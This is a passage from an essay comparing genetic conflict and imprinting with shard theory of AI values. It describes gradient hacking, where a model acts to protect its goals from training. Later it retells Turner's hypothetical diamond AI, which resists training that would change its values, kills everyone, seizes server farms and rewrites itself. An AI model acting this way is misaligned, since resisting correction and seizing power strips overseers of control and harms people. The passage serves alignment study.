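The best evidence on infants' demands comes from two rare disorders. Prader–Willi syndrome results from the loss of genes that are active only when they come from the father, and Angelman syndrome from the loss of maternally active genes in the same region of chromosome 15. If paternal genes promote demands on the mother, babies with Prader–Willi syndrome should demand unusually little, and they do suck poorly, cry weakly and sleep a great deal. Children with Angelman syndrome should demand more, which fits their frequent waking and excessive smiling and laughter. Haig (2010), in *Transfers and transitions*, concludes from such disorders that selection on paternal genes in infants has favoured more intense suckling. From about the age of weaning,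 though, children with Prader–Willi syndrome develop an insatiable appetite, which needs further explanation. The disorders are good evidence that imprinted genes influence how much a baby demands, but not that a healthy baby is torn between demanding more and demanding less.

Age at puberty is an even clearer case, because it involves no motive. Haig considered two possibilities. If an older daughter mainly competes with her younger siblings for food, the genes she inherited from her mother should favour early puberty, so that she leaves home sooner. If she mainly helps to raise them, the same genes should favour late puberty. Girls tend to reach puberty earlier when their fathers are absent, which fits the helper hypothesis, since any younger siblings are then more likely to be half-siblings. But children who inherit both copies of chromosome 14 from their mother also reach puberty early,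 which fits the competitor hypothesis. Under either hypothesis, a girl reaches puberty at a single age. Haig notes that such models usually cannot predict how the genetic conflict will affect the visible trait.

Conflict among the causes of a mind is different from conflict within that mind, and evidence of one does not establish the other. Suppose housemates quarrel over a thermostat and end up setting it to 19 degrees. Their quarrel helped determine the setting, but nothing in the heating system corresponds to the quarrel.

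However, Spurrett's argument from crying shows only that the infant will have some definite set of tendencies, which may still clash. A person might reliably choose to save money in the morning and to spend it in the evening. Genetic conflict gives no reason to expect such a pattern, but the argument does not rule it out. Spurrett also leaves aside how inner conflict feels, because introspection is a poor guide to how the brain works. The cause of the sense of effort that James described and Haig set out to explain therefore remains an open question, and it may not be genetic conflict. In a 2005 lecture, as Azara Blog's *Genomic Conflict and the Divided Self* (2005) reports it, Haig suggested that some choices may be hard because the brain values the options in different "currencies". His example was infidelity, where someone would have to weigh the chance of extra offspring against the risk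 of discovery.

### Parts of the brain as stand-ins for genes

Consistent behaviour might still come from a process that contains opposed agents. Spurrett first considers a brain with a single system for choosing actions. A gene could add, remove, strengthen or weaken a preference in that system. Each change would alter what the animal chooses, but none would create a separate agent inside it.

The genes might still waste resources by opposing one another. In mice, for example, the mother's copy of a gene called *Igf2r* makes a protein that breaks down the growth factor from the father's *Igf2*. Their effects largely cancel, but the mouse still uses energy to make both products. Crying could work the same way, with the opposing genes using energy but having no net effect on the baby's behaviour.

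Many psychologists think the brain has more than one system for choosing actions, such as a fast one based on habit and a slower one that plans. Spurrett points out that separate systems need not have separate interests. The body detects heat and cold with different receptors, which push behaviour in opposite directions, but both help keep the animal within one range of temperatures. It would be a mistake to say that one set wants the animal to be colder and the other wants it to be hotter. Spurrett counts parts of a system as conflicting agents only if they have incompatible preferences about what the whole should do and some means of acting on those preferences.

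Imprinted genes probably could not build such agents from nothing, since they only adjust how active certain genes are. But they might exploit an existing division of labour. If behaviour driven by the hypothalamus tended to benefit paternal genes, and a larger hypothalamus had more influence, then selection could favour paternal genes that enlarge it. The hypothalamus would become what Spurrett calls a proxy for those genes, as one quantity can be a proxy for another in a calculation. The biologist Bernard Crespi and the sociologist Christopher Badcock made a related proposal in 2008. They argued that maternal genes favour thinking about other minds and paternal genes favour thinking about physical causes, and that too strong a tilt towards the first results in psychosis and towards the second in autism. Spurrett finds such ideas reasonable in principle, but they explain the relative strength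 of the two systems, not why the brain has both.

In shard theory, genes influence motives less directly, because they supply reward circuits and the child learns its values from experience. Suppose a father's gene makes milk more rewarding and a mother's gene makes it less so. Both act on the same circuit, and the baby acquires one milk-shard of middling strength. If the mother's gene instead makes the company of siblings more rewarding, the child may acquire a milk-shard and a sibling-shard that sometimes compete, and the genetic conflict would then have contributed to a conflict of motives. But a child with no genetic conflict could acquire the same two shards, since milk and siblings are both good for a child and sometimes call for different actions.

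### Imprinted genes at work in the brain

Higgs, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic investigation of imprinted gene expression and enrichment in the mouse brain*, analysed thirteen datasets on gene activity in single cells. They found that imprinted genes are unusually common among the genes active in the brain, especially in neurons.

Some imprinted genes also affect motivation, including *Ube3a*, the gene behind Angelman syndrome. *Quantifying Genomic Imprinting at Tissue and Cell Resolution in the Brain* describes experiments in which researchers deleted *Ube3a* from particular groups of neurons in mice. Deleting it from one class of inhibitory neurons made seizures more likely. Deleting it from neurons that make tyrosine hydroxylase, an enzyme needed to produce dopamine, changed how the mice sought rewards. An imprinted gene could therefore plausibly influence what an animal learns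 to value, though a change in reward-seeking is not in itself a conflict.

The most detailed behavioural evidence comes from Bonthuis, Steinwand and colleagues (2022), in *Noncanonical genomic imprinting in the monoamine system determines naturalistic foraging*. They studied two genes, *Th* and *Ddc*, that the body needs to make dopamine and related signalling chemicals. In some mice they disabled the copy from the mother, and in others the copy from the father. The 426 mice could leave a home cage to search for seeds in an arena. In a second session four hours later, the seeds were in a new place under the sand. Software sorted more than 22,000 trips from the cage into 237 recurring sequences of behaviour.

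In males, losing the maternal copy of *Ddc* changed how often 22 of these sequences occurred, and losing the paternal copy changed 15 others. In females, only losing the paternal copy had a significant effect. The mother's copy was also more active in some neurons of the hypothalamus, and the father's copy was more active in some cells of the adrenal glands.

The two parents' copies influence different pieces of behaviour, so this is more than a tug-of-war over one level. Spurrett's proxies would require this kind of effect. But genes can have different effects without being in conflict, as genes for the heart and genes for the liver do. To show a conflict, researchers would need evidence that the sequences influenced by maternal copies benefit the mother's relatives at the expense of the father's, or the reverse. One result fits badly with a simple contest between the two parents' copies.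 A two-minute feeding sequence became more frequent in males that had lost the father's copy of *Th*, and also in males that had lost the mother's copy of *Ddc*, so a copy from each parent normally reduced the same behaviour.

*Epigenetics, human imprintome, and chronic diseases* lists two rivals to Haig's theory of imprinting, one based on the coadaptation of genes and the other on defence of the genome against foreign DNA. *Imprinting as Basis for Complex Evolutionary Novelties in Eutherians* adds that many genes remain imprinted at ages when parental care should no longer matter. Some imprinted activity in the brain may therefore be unrelated to conflict between relatives.

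Spurrett's criticism seems to have drawn no detailed reply. Haig's (2020) book *From Darwin to Derrida* includes a chapter called "Intrapersonal Conflict", and *Review of From Darwin to Derrida by David Haig* (Okasha, 2020) describes the book as arguing that conflict within the genome is analogous to psychological conflict. An analogy is a weaker claim than a causal link, and Spurrett's objection does not apply to it. The analogy depends on whether competing motives and competing genes behave alike, whatever produced the motives.

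## How far shards resemble gene factions

Motives could behave like rival genes even if genetic conflict plays no part in forming them. Shards and genes both persist because of what they did in the past, and both act through a larger system they share with others. But they also differ in several ways, and these differences don't all lead to the same prediction about how an agent's values will develop.

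### What it means for a shard to have interests

A shard may be little more than a habit, so "interests" is a strong word for what it has. Pope and Turner wrote in their original post that shards are not full subagents, and estimated that most of them optimize only about as much as a bacterium or a thermostat does. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room is cold, but it does not plan ahead or resist being replaced. A simple juice-shard likewise makes juice plans more likely without planning for its own future.

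Genes make no plans either, so this is not a serious objection to the comparison. In *Game changing mutation*, Edhan and Hellman (2025) show how useful it can be for biologists to treat genes as if they had interests. They model a population whose members carry one copy of each gene, and whose offspring get each gene from either parent with equal probability. Each locus (a gene's place in the genome) is a player in a game, and the alleles available there are its possible moves. All the players get the same payoff, the fitness of the resulting organism. Average fitness then rises until the population settles on a genotype that no change at a single locus could improve. The population changes as if the loci were all cooperating, even though none of them decides anything.

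The genes have a common payoff because inheritance is fair. Meiotic drive makes inheritance unfair, so under it they would no longer have a common payoff. A thermostat-like shard can also be a faction, since a faction needs no plans of its own.

Ngo thinks Pope and Turner were wrong to stress how simple shards are. Ngo considers the literal content of shard theory hardly a theory, because many machine-learning researchers already assume that networks are sets of heuristics, or rules of thumb. Ngo would find it more useful to study how heuristics combine into subagents, and how those combine into larger subagents that are more goal-directed at each level, an old idea that Marvin Minsky developed in *Society of Mind*. For example, concern for other people may begin as scattered reactions and develop into a utilitarian's far-reaching plans. Ngo thinks shard theorists are so keen to refute the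 picture of a single rational maximizer that they neglect how rational agents could emerge from shards.

Another critic made a similar point about the theory's account of development. It begins with rules such as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that have beliefs and desires and negotiate a values handshake, but it doesn't explain what happens in between. It was already unclear how a bag of heuristics becomes an agent, and the theory seems to raise the same problem on a smaller scale for every shard. Turner agreed that the gap was substantial, and mentioned an attempt to write out in pseudocode how shards might plan reflectively. Turner told Ngo that shard theory describes interlocking heuristics that gradually build up intelligence, whereas others usually imagine a collection of shallow statistical functions. By then Turner had moved from theory to experiments, partly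 to check whether real systems form several situational shards, and found some evidence of this in a maze-solving network.

The critics seem to be right about the gap, and it limits how much we can learn about shards from biology. A driving allele can become more elaborate over a million years, but it never becomes able to make a deal, which a shard might. Genetics is a reasonable guide to shards while they are like thermostats, but economics or politics may be a better one if they come to plan. One researcher with a similar theory of the mind calls a part of it "agenty" if describing the part in terms of goals is an efficient way to predict it. A shard that kept finding new routes to juice would meet this test, but a reflex to grab any pouch in view would not, because it is easier to describe as a reflex than in terms of a goal. The test doesn't show whether values will stay plural, but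 shards can bargain only if some of them, or the agent on their behalf, can consider an offer.

### Places in the next generation and influence on the next decision

Alleles at the same locus compete for a place in the offspring. Their shares of the population add up to one, so an allele can become more common only if its rivals become rarer. Genes at different loci don't compete in this way.

Shards compete for influence on what the agent does. Within a single decision, this resembles alleles competing for the same locus, because a child can't spend the same hour at the playground and at a friend's house. But two shards that are active in different situations are more like genes at different loci. Someone can be a ruthless chess player and a gentle parent for decades without either value interfering with the other. Different values can more easily last together while their situations stay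 separate. Long-term planning makes the situations harder to keep separate, since a decision such as whether to take a job in another city affects friends, family, money and chess at once.

It is also less clear what counts as a gain for a shard. A gene gains only by leaving more copies. A shard could gain because what it favours comes about or because its influence grows, and one can happen without the other. Suppose someone campaigns for years to get lorries out of the village, and the council finally builds a bypass. The campaigner hardly thinks about traffic again. The value has little further effect on what the campaigner does because it has been satisfied.

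The juice-shard bids for juice, not for its own growth. It would favour more influence for itself only if the world model predicted that this would bring more juice. Genes need no such prediction, because any allele that raises its own transmission becomes more common whether or not anything represents that result. A struggle for influence is therefore automatic among genes but not among shards, which weakens one argument for expecting a takeover. Something more like the genetic case can still arise by accident. For example, a gambling habit can take a person to the casino, where the habit is most likely to be reinforced further.

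### Selection among copies and adjustment of one network

Natural selection and the training of neural networks have a common mathematical form. Biologists describe a change in the average value $\bar\theta$ of some trait with the Price equation,

$$\Delta\bar\theta = \mathrm{Cov}(w,\theta) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta\theta),$$

where $w$ is relative fitness. The covariance is the part of the change that occurs because individuals with some trait values leave more offspring than others. The remaining term covers changes in the trait itself between parent and offspring. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives from this a more general equation,

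$$\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi.$$

Here $f$ is a force towards better performance, $M$ rescales that force, $b$ covers effects such as momentum, and $\xi$ is random noise. The equation describes both an evolving population and the gradient descent that trains a single network.

This is weaker support for the comparison than it may seem. Frank shows that the same equation covers Bayesian updating and Newton's method. Newton's method is a way of finding the best value of a function, and it involves no factions. Frank also describes the law as a way of dividing change into parts, not as a hypothesis that evidence could refute.

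The terms mean different things in the two cases. In a population, $M$ measures how much individuals vary. If the force on a trait is 3 and the variance is 0.2, the average moves by 0.6, but if every individual has the same trait value, the average doesn't move, however strong the force. Gradient descent works on a single network and needs no such variation. It calculates how a small change to each weight would affect performance, then changes all the weights together.

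A toy model shows what this means for shards. Suppose one shard bids $x$ for plan A, another bids $y$ for plan B, and the network chooses A with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-y)}}.$$

If the plans bring rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, gradient training changes $x$ in proportion to

$$p(1-p)(R_A - R_B),$$

and changes $y$ by the same amount in the opposite direction. For two alleles at one locus, Edhan and Hellman's equations have the same shape. An allele with a share $q$ of the population grows at the rate $q(1-q)(w_A - w_B)$, where the $w$'s are the average fitnesses that go with the two alleles. In both cases change is slow when one side almost always wins. With a reward difference of 1, the expression for $x$ is 0.25 when the plans are equally likely, and about 0.01 when the network chooses A 99% of the time.

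However, a driving allele can also succeed through its inflated transmission, the $k$ in the earlier expression $2k(1-c)$. The formula for $x$ has no comparable term. A shard that lowers the reward in some situation will, on average, lose strength there. Gradient training therefore has no straightforward counterpart to the basic form of genetic conflict, in which a harmful part spreads because it is passed on more than its fair share.

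The closest parallel to a gene faction would be a part of a neural network that gets credit for successes it didn't cause. A reader of Holly Elmore's essay on this comparison pointed to Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program from around 1980, which developed its own heuristics and scored their usefulness. One heuristic got a very high score by recording itself as the discoverer of other heuristics. Eurisko was not a neural network, and its method of assigning credit was much easier to exploit than a gradient.

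This difference favours consolidation, but only in that training pulls every shard towards whatever earns reward. Many different values can earn reward, so the shards need not converge on a single value. Where two plans earn equal reward, or a situation never comes up in training, the formula does not imply that either shard will change.

### Pope's case against learning from evolution

Pope doubts for other reasons that evolution is a good guide to AI. *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* responds to people who take the gap between genetic fitness and what humans want as a warning that an AI may also end up wanting something other than what its training rewards. Pope recommends looking instead at how individual people acquire values from their own rewards and experience.

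Evolution shapes minds indirectly. It selects genes, the genes specify a brain that can learn, and learning then shapes what the person thinks and wants. Gradient descent acts directly on the network that does the thinking, much as learning acts directly on a brain. A genome also has far fewer adjustable parts than a brain or a large network. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, adds that an animal's death erases everything it learned, and that its generation passes on, through reproduction, only a slight shift in how common various traits are. A network keeps what it has learned, and the next round of training starts from there.

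Pope also thinks that human learning provides more evidence than human evolution. Researchers can study billions of living people with different brains and upbringings, whereas the human species evolved only once, long ago. Finally, Pope argues that evolution had almost no chance of making people value genetic fitness as such. None of our ancestors had the concept, so they did not differ in how much they valued it (in Frank's terms, the relevant part of $M$ was zero), and selection can't act on a trait that doesn't vary.

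Pope roughly estimated that evolution should provide 4% of our evidence about how training shapes values, and human learning about 60%. The rest would come from sources such as economics, politics, microbial ecology and game theory. Pope said these figures were not very deeply considered, and later moved much of the weight to results from machine learning. One reader objected that developers have to find suitable reward functions for AI, and that this search is more like evolution than like growing up. Pope replied that people born blind lack all the rewards connected with vision and still acquire ordinary human values, so those values can't be very sensitive to the details of the reward.

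Much of Pope's argument does not apply to the comparison with gene factions. That comparison draws on many species and on conflicts that biologists can observe today, including in experiments with flies, so the complaint that evidence is scarce and inaccessible is much weaker here. The comparison also concerns how the parts of a system affect one another, while Pope was writing about whether a system ends up with the goal that its training rewarded. But Pope's point about the difference between evolution and training does apply, and it damages the comparison, because genes compete through bodies that live and die, while training adjusts shards directly and together.

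Ngo has nevertheless used genes to make a different point about values. Some genes, such as those for chlorophyll in plants, hardly ever change, because they came early and so many later genes depend on them that replacing them would break too much. An observer who thought that evolution treated these genes as ends and all other genes as means would be mistaken, but could still predict quite well which changes occur. Ngo suggests that human values work in the same way. We adopt some values early, develop strategies for achieving them, and build further strategies on those, until the early values are hard to remove.

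One reader objected that this treats the evolution of a whole species as an agent, when it makes more sense to assign interests to individual genes. The objection is reasonable, but Ngo's point about dependence holds whether or not species or genes have interests. If it also holds for trained networks, early values are more likely to survive, even ones that no longer earn much reward by themselves.

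### Policing without recombination

Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, wrote the essay on meiosis and machine learning in 2022 and published it later. It compares meiotic drive with gradient hacking, a mostly theoretical possibility in which a model, or part of one, influences how training changes it. Elmore thinks cancer, in which a line of cells escapes the body's controls, is the best biological comparison for a model that understood its training and acted to protect its goals. Meiotic drive is more like a circuit that has no such understanding and persists only because training doesn't reach it, or because changing it would make the network worse at its task. Elmore calls these ideas speculative. A colleague who worked with Elmore on genetic conflict later wrote that they had learned a lot from the work but that it had produced no insights that generalised.

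According to Elmore, recombination is "the major genetic alignment technology", and gradient descent has no direct counterpart to it. Recombination keeps separating alleles from the alleles they work with, so an allele can spread reliably only by helping to build a fit organism in combination with almost any others. Elmore compares recombination to a government or company moving its staff around so that no team settles into its own way of doing things.

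*Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (2012) calls this ability to work with many genetic partners "mixability", and presents the theory that mixability is what natural selection promotes in sexual species. Suppose an allele gives its carriers a fitness of 1.3 alongside one particular partner, which 10% of the population has, and 0.95 alongside any other. Its average fitness is 0.985. A rival allele that gives 1.02 with any partner will spread while the first declines, even though the fittest combination contains the first allele. A shard has the same partners at every step of training, so a shard that works well with only one of them could persist.

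Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, describe a method that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step of training. They give the mixability theory of sex as one motivation for it. Because a unit's partners may be switched off, the unit has to do something useful by itself or with just a few others. The paper also compares groups of units to conspiracies. A plot that needs fifty people to play their parts can work if there is time to rehearse and conditions stay the same, but ten plots of five people each are more likely to work if conditions change.

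Dropout is only a partial counterpart to recombination. It disrupts alliances during training, but every unit remains at the end, and none has to win a place in an offspring. Dropout might matter most in large language models, but Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) note in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* that developers no longer use it for these models, which typically see each piece of training text only once. They trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters with and without dropout, and those without it did better on their tests of language ability.

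A closer match to sex is model merging, in which developers combine the weights of separately trained networks. Gilestro (2026) draws this comparison in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*. Merging specialised language models produced offspring that did better than every parent. Merging failed when the parents had learned conflicting conventions, but not when they had merely drifted apart. If values behave like other learned conventions, two models whose values favour opposite actions in the same situation would presumably be hard to merge.

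Gilestro describes training a model on a single parent's output as asexual reproduction. Rare abilities disappear first, and once every copy in a lineage has lost an ability, training on the lineage's own output can't restore it. Outside data slows the loss. In Gilestro's basic model, adding $m$ real examples in each generation to a much larger inherited sample keeps about $2m/(2m+1)$ of the original diversity, which is two thirds for one example and 95% for ten. Keeping a particular rare item takes many more examples, about as many as it takes for the item to turn up once. These results concern capabilities and patterns of behaviour in general, and nobody seems to have tested whether a seldom-used value disappears in the same way.

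The comparison with asexual species also shows why the lack of recombination matters less than Elmore's essay might suggest. In a species that reproduces by cloning, every offspring gets the whole genome, so no gene can enter more of the offspring than its neighbours do. Sex makes meiotic drive possible and also provides part of the defence against it. A network likewise carries all its shards forward together through further training, so it has neither the safeguard of recombination nor the main kind of cheating that recombination restrains. Still, nothing regularly breaks up large groups of shards that reinforce one another. A large bloc of values could therefore form more easily than a large faction of genes, which somewhat favours takeover.

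The suppression of selfish genes has a better counterpart in the toy model. Suppose training begins with bids of $x = 3$ and $y = 1$, so the network chooses plan A 88% of the time, but plan B earns more reward. Gradient training lowers $x$ and raises $y$ equally. When they reach 0.5 and 3.5, the network chooses A only about 5% of the time. But the first shard still bids for A, and has mostly just been outbid. When the second shard is inactive, so that $y$ is 0, the network would choose A 62% of the time. This resembles crosses between fly strains that reveal a hidden driver.

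This model has no equivalent of the parliament of genes, however. A suppressor gene spreads because its own copies do better, whereas the training algorithm strengthens the second shard from outside, in response to a reward that the developers chose. Training favours unity only in the situations it covers, and even there the unity may be superficial.

### Foresight

Unlike genes, a person can foresee a conflict between their values and try to prevent it. Someone who wants both a demanding career and time with their children can see years ahead that a promotion will bring the two into conflict, and may ask for shorter hours before accepting it. In Scott and West's model, a strong distorter replaces a milder one even though its strength will trigger a suppressor that eliminates it.

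A shard can be something like a thermostat and needs no foresight of its own, because the shards share a world model and a planner. When the planner evaluates the promotion, the world model predicts missed bedtimes, so the family-shard bids against the plan. If the planner then finds a version of the job with free evenings, both shards can bid for it. Pope and Turner also expect training to discourage open conflict. A child who turns towards the juice, then towards a friendly adult, then back to the juice gets neither, so learning should favour plans that combine several shards' bids coherently.

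Pope has described moral philosophy as a negotiation of this kind. Suppose someone's ordinary moral values don't clearly settle which charity to support, and the person considers utilitarianism. It settles that question, but it also applies to lying and killing, where the older values already guide the person well. The person can search for cases where utilitarianism conflicts badly with those values, and respond to each by modifying the new value, restricting it to questions such as charity, or rejecting it. Pope thinks any learning system with complex rewards will probably need some process like this. Genes, by contrast, can't test a mutation against imagined cases before it spreads.

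Foresight is the biggest difference between shards and genes, and it makes settlements possible, which might be lasting coalitions or compromise utility functions. But it also makes a deliberate takeover possible, since the agent can foresee which changes to itself would give one value control. Any negotiation is likely to favour the shards that are active at the time. Someone deciding whether to accept the promotion may give the family-shard less weight at the office than at home.

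Negotiation also requires separate parties, and shards may not be separate enough. Pope gives the example of a three-layer network trained by reinforcement. We can regard it as one agent or as three agents that pass messages to one another, and the training is identical either way. If each layer handled a different task, and credit assignment changed only the layer responsible, the layers would develop different values and the network's behaviour would be a kind of consensus among them. In real networks, specialization is partial and credit assignment is noisy, so Pope imagines a continuous distribution of possible internal agents and uses "shard" for the dense regions within it.

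Biologists sometimes struggle to tell where a selfish element ends, but they can count the copies of an allele. They can also estimate what share of a genome would gain from a given distortion, and Leigh's argument depends on that share being small. If shards are dense regions with no sharp edges, there may be no fact about how many there are or which of them form a majority. An agent could still have conflicting values, just as a country can have regional accents without a definite number of them. But we could not predict the outcome of a conflict by counting the shards on each side, and a change in the agent's values might look more like a gradual shift in the distribution than like a bargain between factions or a takeover by one of them.

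The table sets out the five points of comparison.

| Point | What matches | What fails | Outcome the difference favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests | Neither needs plans of its own to count as a faction | Shards may develop into agents, and may not be countable | None by itself, though it decides whether bargaining is possible |
| What they compete for | Success in the past brings a larger role later | Shards active in different situations need not compete, and a satisfied shard may lose influence | Lasting pluralism |
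| Selection | Both processes favour what performs well | One reward adjusts all the shards together, with no unfair copying | Consolidation around what earns reward, in the situations that training covers |
| Policing | A rival can outbid a shard, much as a suppressor silences a gene | Nothing regularly breaks up large alliances | Takeover, though only weakly |
| Foresight | Almost nothing | Shards share a planner that can predict conflicts | A coalition or compromise, or else a deliberate takeover |

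## The argument that reflection merges shards into one utility function

Turner has argued that an agent able to reflect would settle the conflicts among its shards in a way that tends towards expected-utility maximization. Shards that are active in different situations undercut one another, so the agent gets less of what it values than it could. An agent that can reflect will notice this waste. Some joint policy would usually serve all the shards better, and the agent can adopt it if it can change itself. Turner made this argument in 2022 as part of the diamond story, and returned to it in 2024 in answer to questions from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about decision theory and AI.

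### How the diamond AI finds out about its shards

The developers in the story start with a network that has learned about the world by predicting data and imitating people. They reward it for approaching diamonds, then give it harder tasks, such as mazes and simulated chess, with a diamond at the end of each. Because a diamond is present at every reward, the diamond-shard grows strongest, but the AI also acquires shards for power, games, human approval and reward itself. Turner made up the details to have something concrete to examine and did not offer the story as a forecast.

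The AI learns about its own shards because it is still learning to predict what it will observe, and what it observes depends partly on what it does. Turner gives the example of someone who craves pretzels only when a bag is close by. If this person doesn't know about the craving and plans to walk past the bag on the way out of the house, they will wrongly expect to leave without eating any. An agent that predicts its own future well therefore has to know which situations activate which shards.

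This knowledge lets the AI see threats to its values, such as further training that weakens the diamond-shard or an unfamiliar situation that puts the power-shard in charge. Either would lead to fewer diamonds, so the diamond-shard bids against plans that allow them. The AI also kills everyone and takes over the world's server farms, which Turner permits because the exercise was only about getting diamonds. The AI then has plenty of time to improve itself, and it finds that its shards waste opportunities, as when it stops to look at nearby diamonds and misses distant ones. It performs the values handshake and ends up with one utility function that applies in every situation.

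### Dogs and diamonds

Dai's questions came in the discussion under Turner's *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), an essay on misleading terms in AI safety. Dai asked whether an agent made of shards would eventually become something like an expected-utility maximizer, either because the shards agreed on a compromise or because some overpowered the rest. Turner thought many such agents would, but considered this a fairly mild claim.

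Turner's example was a mind that cares about dogs in some situations and about diamonds in others. The dog-shard makes the mind daydream about dogs when it should be working. The mind ends up with fewer diamonds and less time caring for dogs, so both shards would do better if the daydreaming stopped.

This is an easy case, like the diamond AI's detour, because no shard loses from the change. In such cases the agent only has to predict the consequences correctly. A settlement is harder to reach when each shard has to give something up.

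Suppose an agent faces two situations equally often. The dog-shard is active in situation A and the diamond-shard in situation B. Each option gives the agent some number of dogs and diamonds, listed in that order.

| Situation | Active shard | What it picks | The alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dog-shard | (3, 0) | (2, 4) |
| B | Diamond-shard | (0, 3) | (4, 2) |

Each shard picks the option with more of what it favours, and over the two situations the agent gets (3, 3). If the agent had made the other choice both times, it would have got (6, 6).

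Better prediction alone would not fix this. Picking (3, 0) in A brings one more dog whatever the agent does in B, so even a dog-shard with perfect foresight would bid for it. The diamond-shard has the same incentive in B. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. The shards can escape it only if something links the two choices.

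A shared utility function would do that. Let the agent give dogs a weight $w$ and diamonds the rest, and always maximize

$$U = w \cdot \text{dogs} + (1-w)\cdot \text{diamonds}.$$

In situation A, (3, 0) scores $3w$ and (2, 4) scores $4 - 2w$, which is higher if $w$ is below 0.8. In situation B, (0, 3) scores $3 - 3w$ and (4, 2) scores $2 + 2w$, which is higher if $w$ is above 0.2. Any weight between 0.2 and 0.8 therefore selects the better pair. The shards could disagree widely about the right weight and still both gain from adopting one in this range.

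If one situation is much more common than the other, the shards may have a deal available that benefits both but no weighted sum that reliably leads to it. Suppose A comes up nine times for every B. Left to themselves, the shards get 27 dogs and 3 diamonds. With a weight on dogs between 0.2 and 0.8, the agent gets 22 dogs and 38 diamonds, so the dog-shard is worse off. With a weight above 0.8, it gets 31 dogs and 2 diamonds, so the diamond-shard is slightly worse off. Both would gain if the agent took (4, 2) in B and (2, 4) in one of the nine A's, for a total of (30, 6). But this policy gets the top score only at a weight of 0.8, where (22, 38) and (31, 2) score just as well, so the agent would need a further rule to choose among them.

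### From avoiding waste to a weighted sum

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is a Pareto improvement on it. If Turner's argument works, the agent ends up with such a policy. Two mathematical results connect Pareto-optimal policies with weighted sums, under different assumptions.

We can plot each policy as a point, with dogs along one axis and diamonds along the other. If the agent can also choose between policies at random, and each shard ranks policies only by the average amount it can expect of what it values, the available points fill a region with no dents in its edge. Every Pareto-optimal point then lies on a straight line that has the whole region on one side. The slope of that line gives weights for dogs and diamonds under which no other point has a higher weighted total.

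Without randomization, a Pareto-optimal policy might not maximize any weighted sum of the shards' utilities. Suppose the only policies gave two shards utilities of (7, 2), (2, 7) and (4, 4). The last would be Pareto-optimal, but no weights would select it, because with weights that sum to 1 it scores 4 and one of the others always scores at least 4.5.

The geometry also doesn't show that an efficient agent must use weights. *Total utilitarianism is fine* makes this point about societies, where a rule such as helping the worst-off can lead to a Pareto-optimal outcome. An agent that maximized the smaller of its two totals, dogs or diamonds, would also choose (6, 6).

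The economist John Harsanyi proved a stronger result in 1955. Pivato and Tchouante (2024) describe it as the foundation of a large literature on collective decisions. Harsanyi assumed that every individual maximizes expected utility, that the planner who decides for them does too, and that the planner respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, for example, then so is the planner. It follows that the planner's utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones,

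$$U(x) = \sum_i w_i\, u_i(x) + c.$$

Suppose an agent has two shards, one that cares only about the expected number of dogs and one that cares only about the expected number of diamonds. If two gambles offer the same expected numbers of both, the shards are indifferent between them, so the agent must be too. The value it assigns to a gamble can therefore depend only on those two numbers. Because the agent maximizes expected utility, it must also value a coin toss between two outcomes at the average of their separate values. To meet both conditions, it must assign a fixed value to each dog and a fixed value to each diamond. If the agent also prefers whatever both shards prefer, neither value can be negative.

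*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that acts for many people. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to have an AI do what people would want if they knew more and thought better.) The post argues that the AI should add up people's utilities, because any other method could lead it to a choice that is worse for everyone.

However, the theorem cannot show that a collection of shards will become an agent that maximizes expected utility, which is much of what Turner's argument is meant to establish. It assumes that the agent as a whole already does so, and shows only what form its utility function must then have.

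The theorem's other assumptions are easier to relax. Harsanyi assumes that each individual ranks every option, but a juice-shard probably has no ranking of chess openings. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, allow both the individuals and the group to leave some options unranked, and find that the group then has a set of weightings instead of one. An agent that accepted every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 would still rank (6, 6) above (7, 2) and (2, 7), but would not rank those two against each other.

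The agent may also respect unanimity only approximately, but merging the shards would then give nearly the same result. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that if the agent's utility function violates the unanimity conditions by a small amount, it stays within half that amount of a weighted sum of the shards' utility functions.

Shards fit the theorem better than people do in one respect. People who disagree about probabilities may all favour the same plan for incompatible reasons, so a planner generally can't satisfy the full unanimity condition. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler use a more limited condition to recover weighted sums of both beliefs and utilities. Shards mostly avoid this difficulty because they all rely on the same world model.

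### Which shards take part

In Turner's account, only the shards active at the time of the handshake take part in it. In the dogs-and-diamonds example, suppose the agent reflects in situation A, with only the dog-shard active. The policy that brings the most dogs is to take (3, 0) in A and (4, 2) in B, for a total of (7, 2). The dog-shard would bid to rewrite the agent to follow this policy, and the diamond-shard would not be active to bid against it.

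Thinking about diamonds may be enough to activate the diamond-shard, since shards respond to what the world model represents, not only to what the agent sees. If so, an agent that considers its whole future will activate most of its shards, though they may not all be at full strength. For example, many people find it easier to plan a diet after dinner than before it, perhaps because imagining future meals activates their food-shard only weakly when they are full.

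Another of Turner's examples shows that a narrow shard may have little influence on a person's plans. A man is kind in general but becomes violently angry with his wife whenever they stay at a particular holiday house. If he knows this about himself, when he is elsewhere he will avoid the house and try to get rid of the anger. This makes him more consistent without any bargain between shards, because the anger was never active when he made his plans.

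The diamond AI's concern for human approval is in a similar position. Turner describes it as weak and mainly active near people in settings like those of early training. By the time of the handshake, the AI has killed all the people, so little is left to activate that concern.

One reader of the story expected the final utility function to reflect mostly the one or few shards closest to the planning process, such as a drive for power or for doing science. An urge to eat ice cream on sight would be more like a quirk that the agent plans around than a value that shapes the function. Another reader suggested training the reflection itself, by prompting the AI to reflect and rewarding it when it concludes that it wants more diamonds. That might work, but the outcome would then depend on how the developers trained the AI to reflect as well as on the shards it had beforehand.

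### What sets the weights

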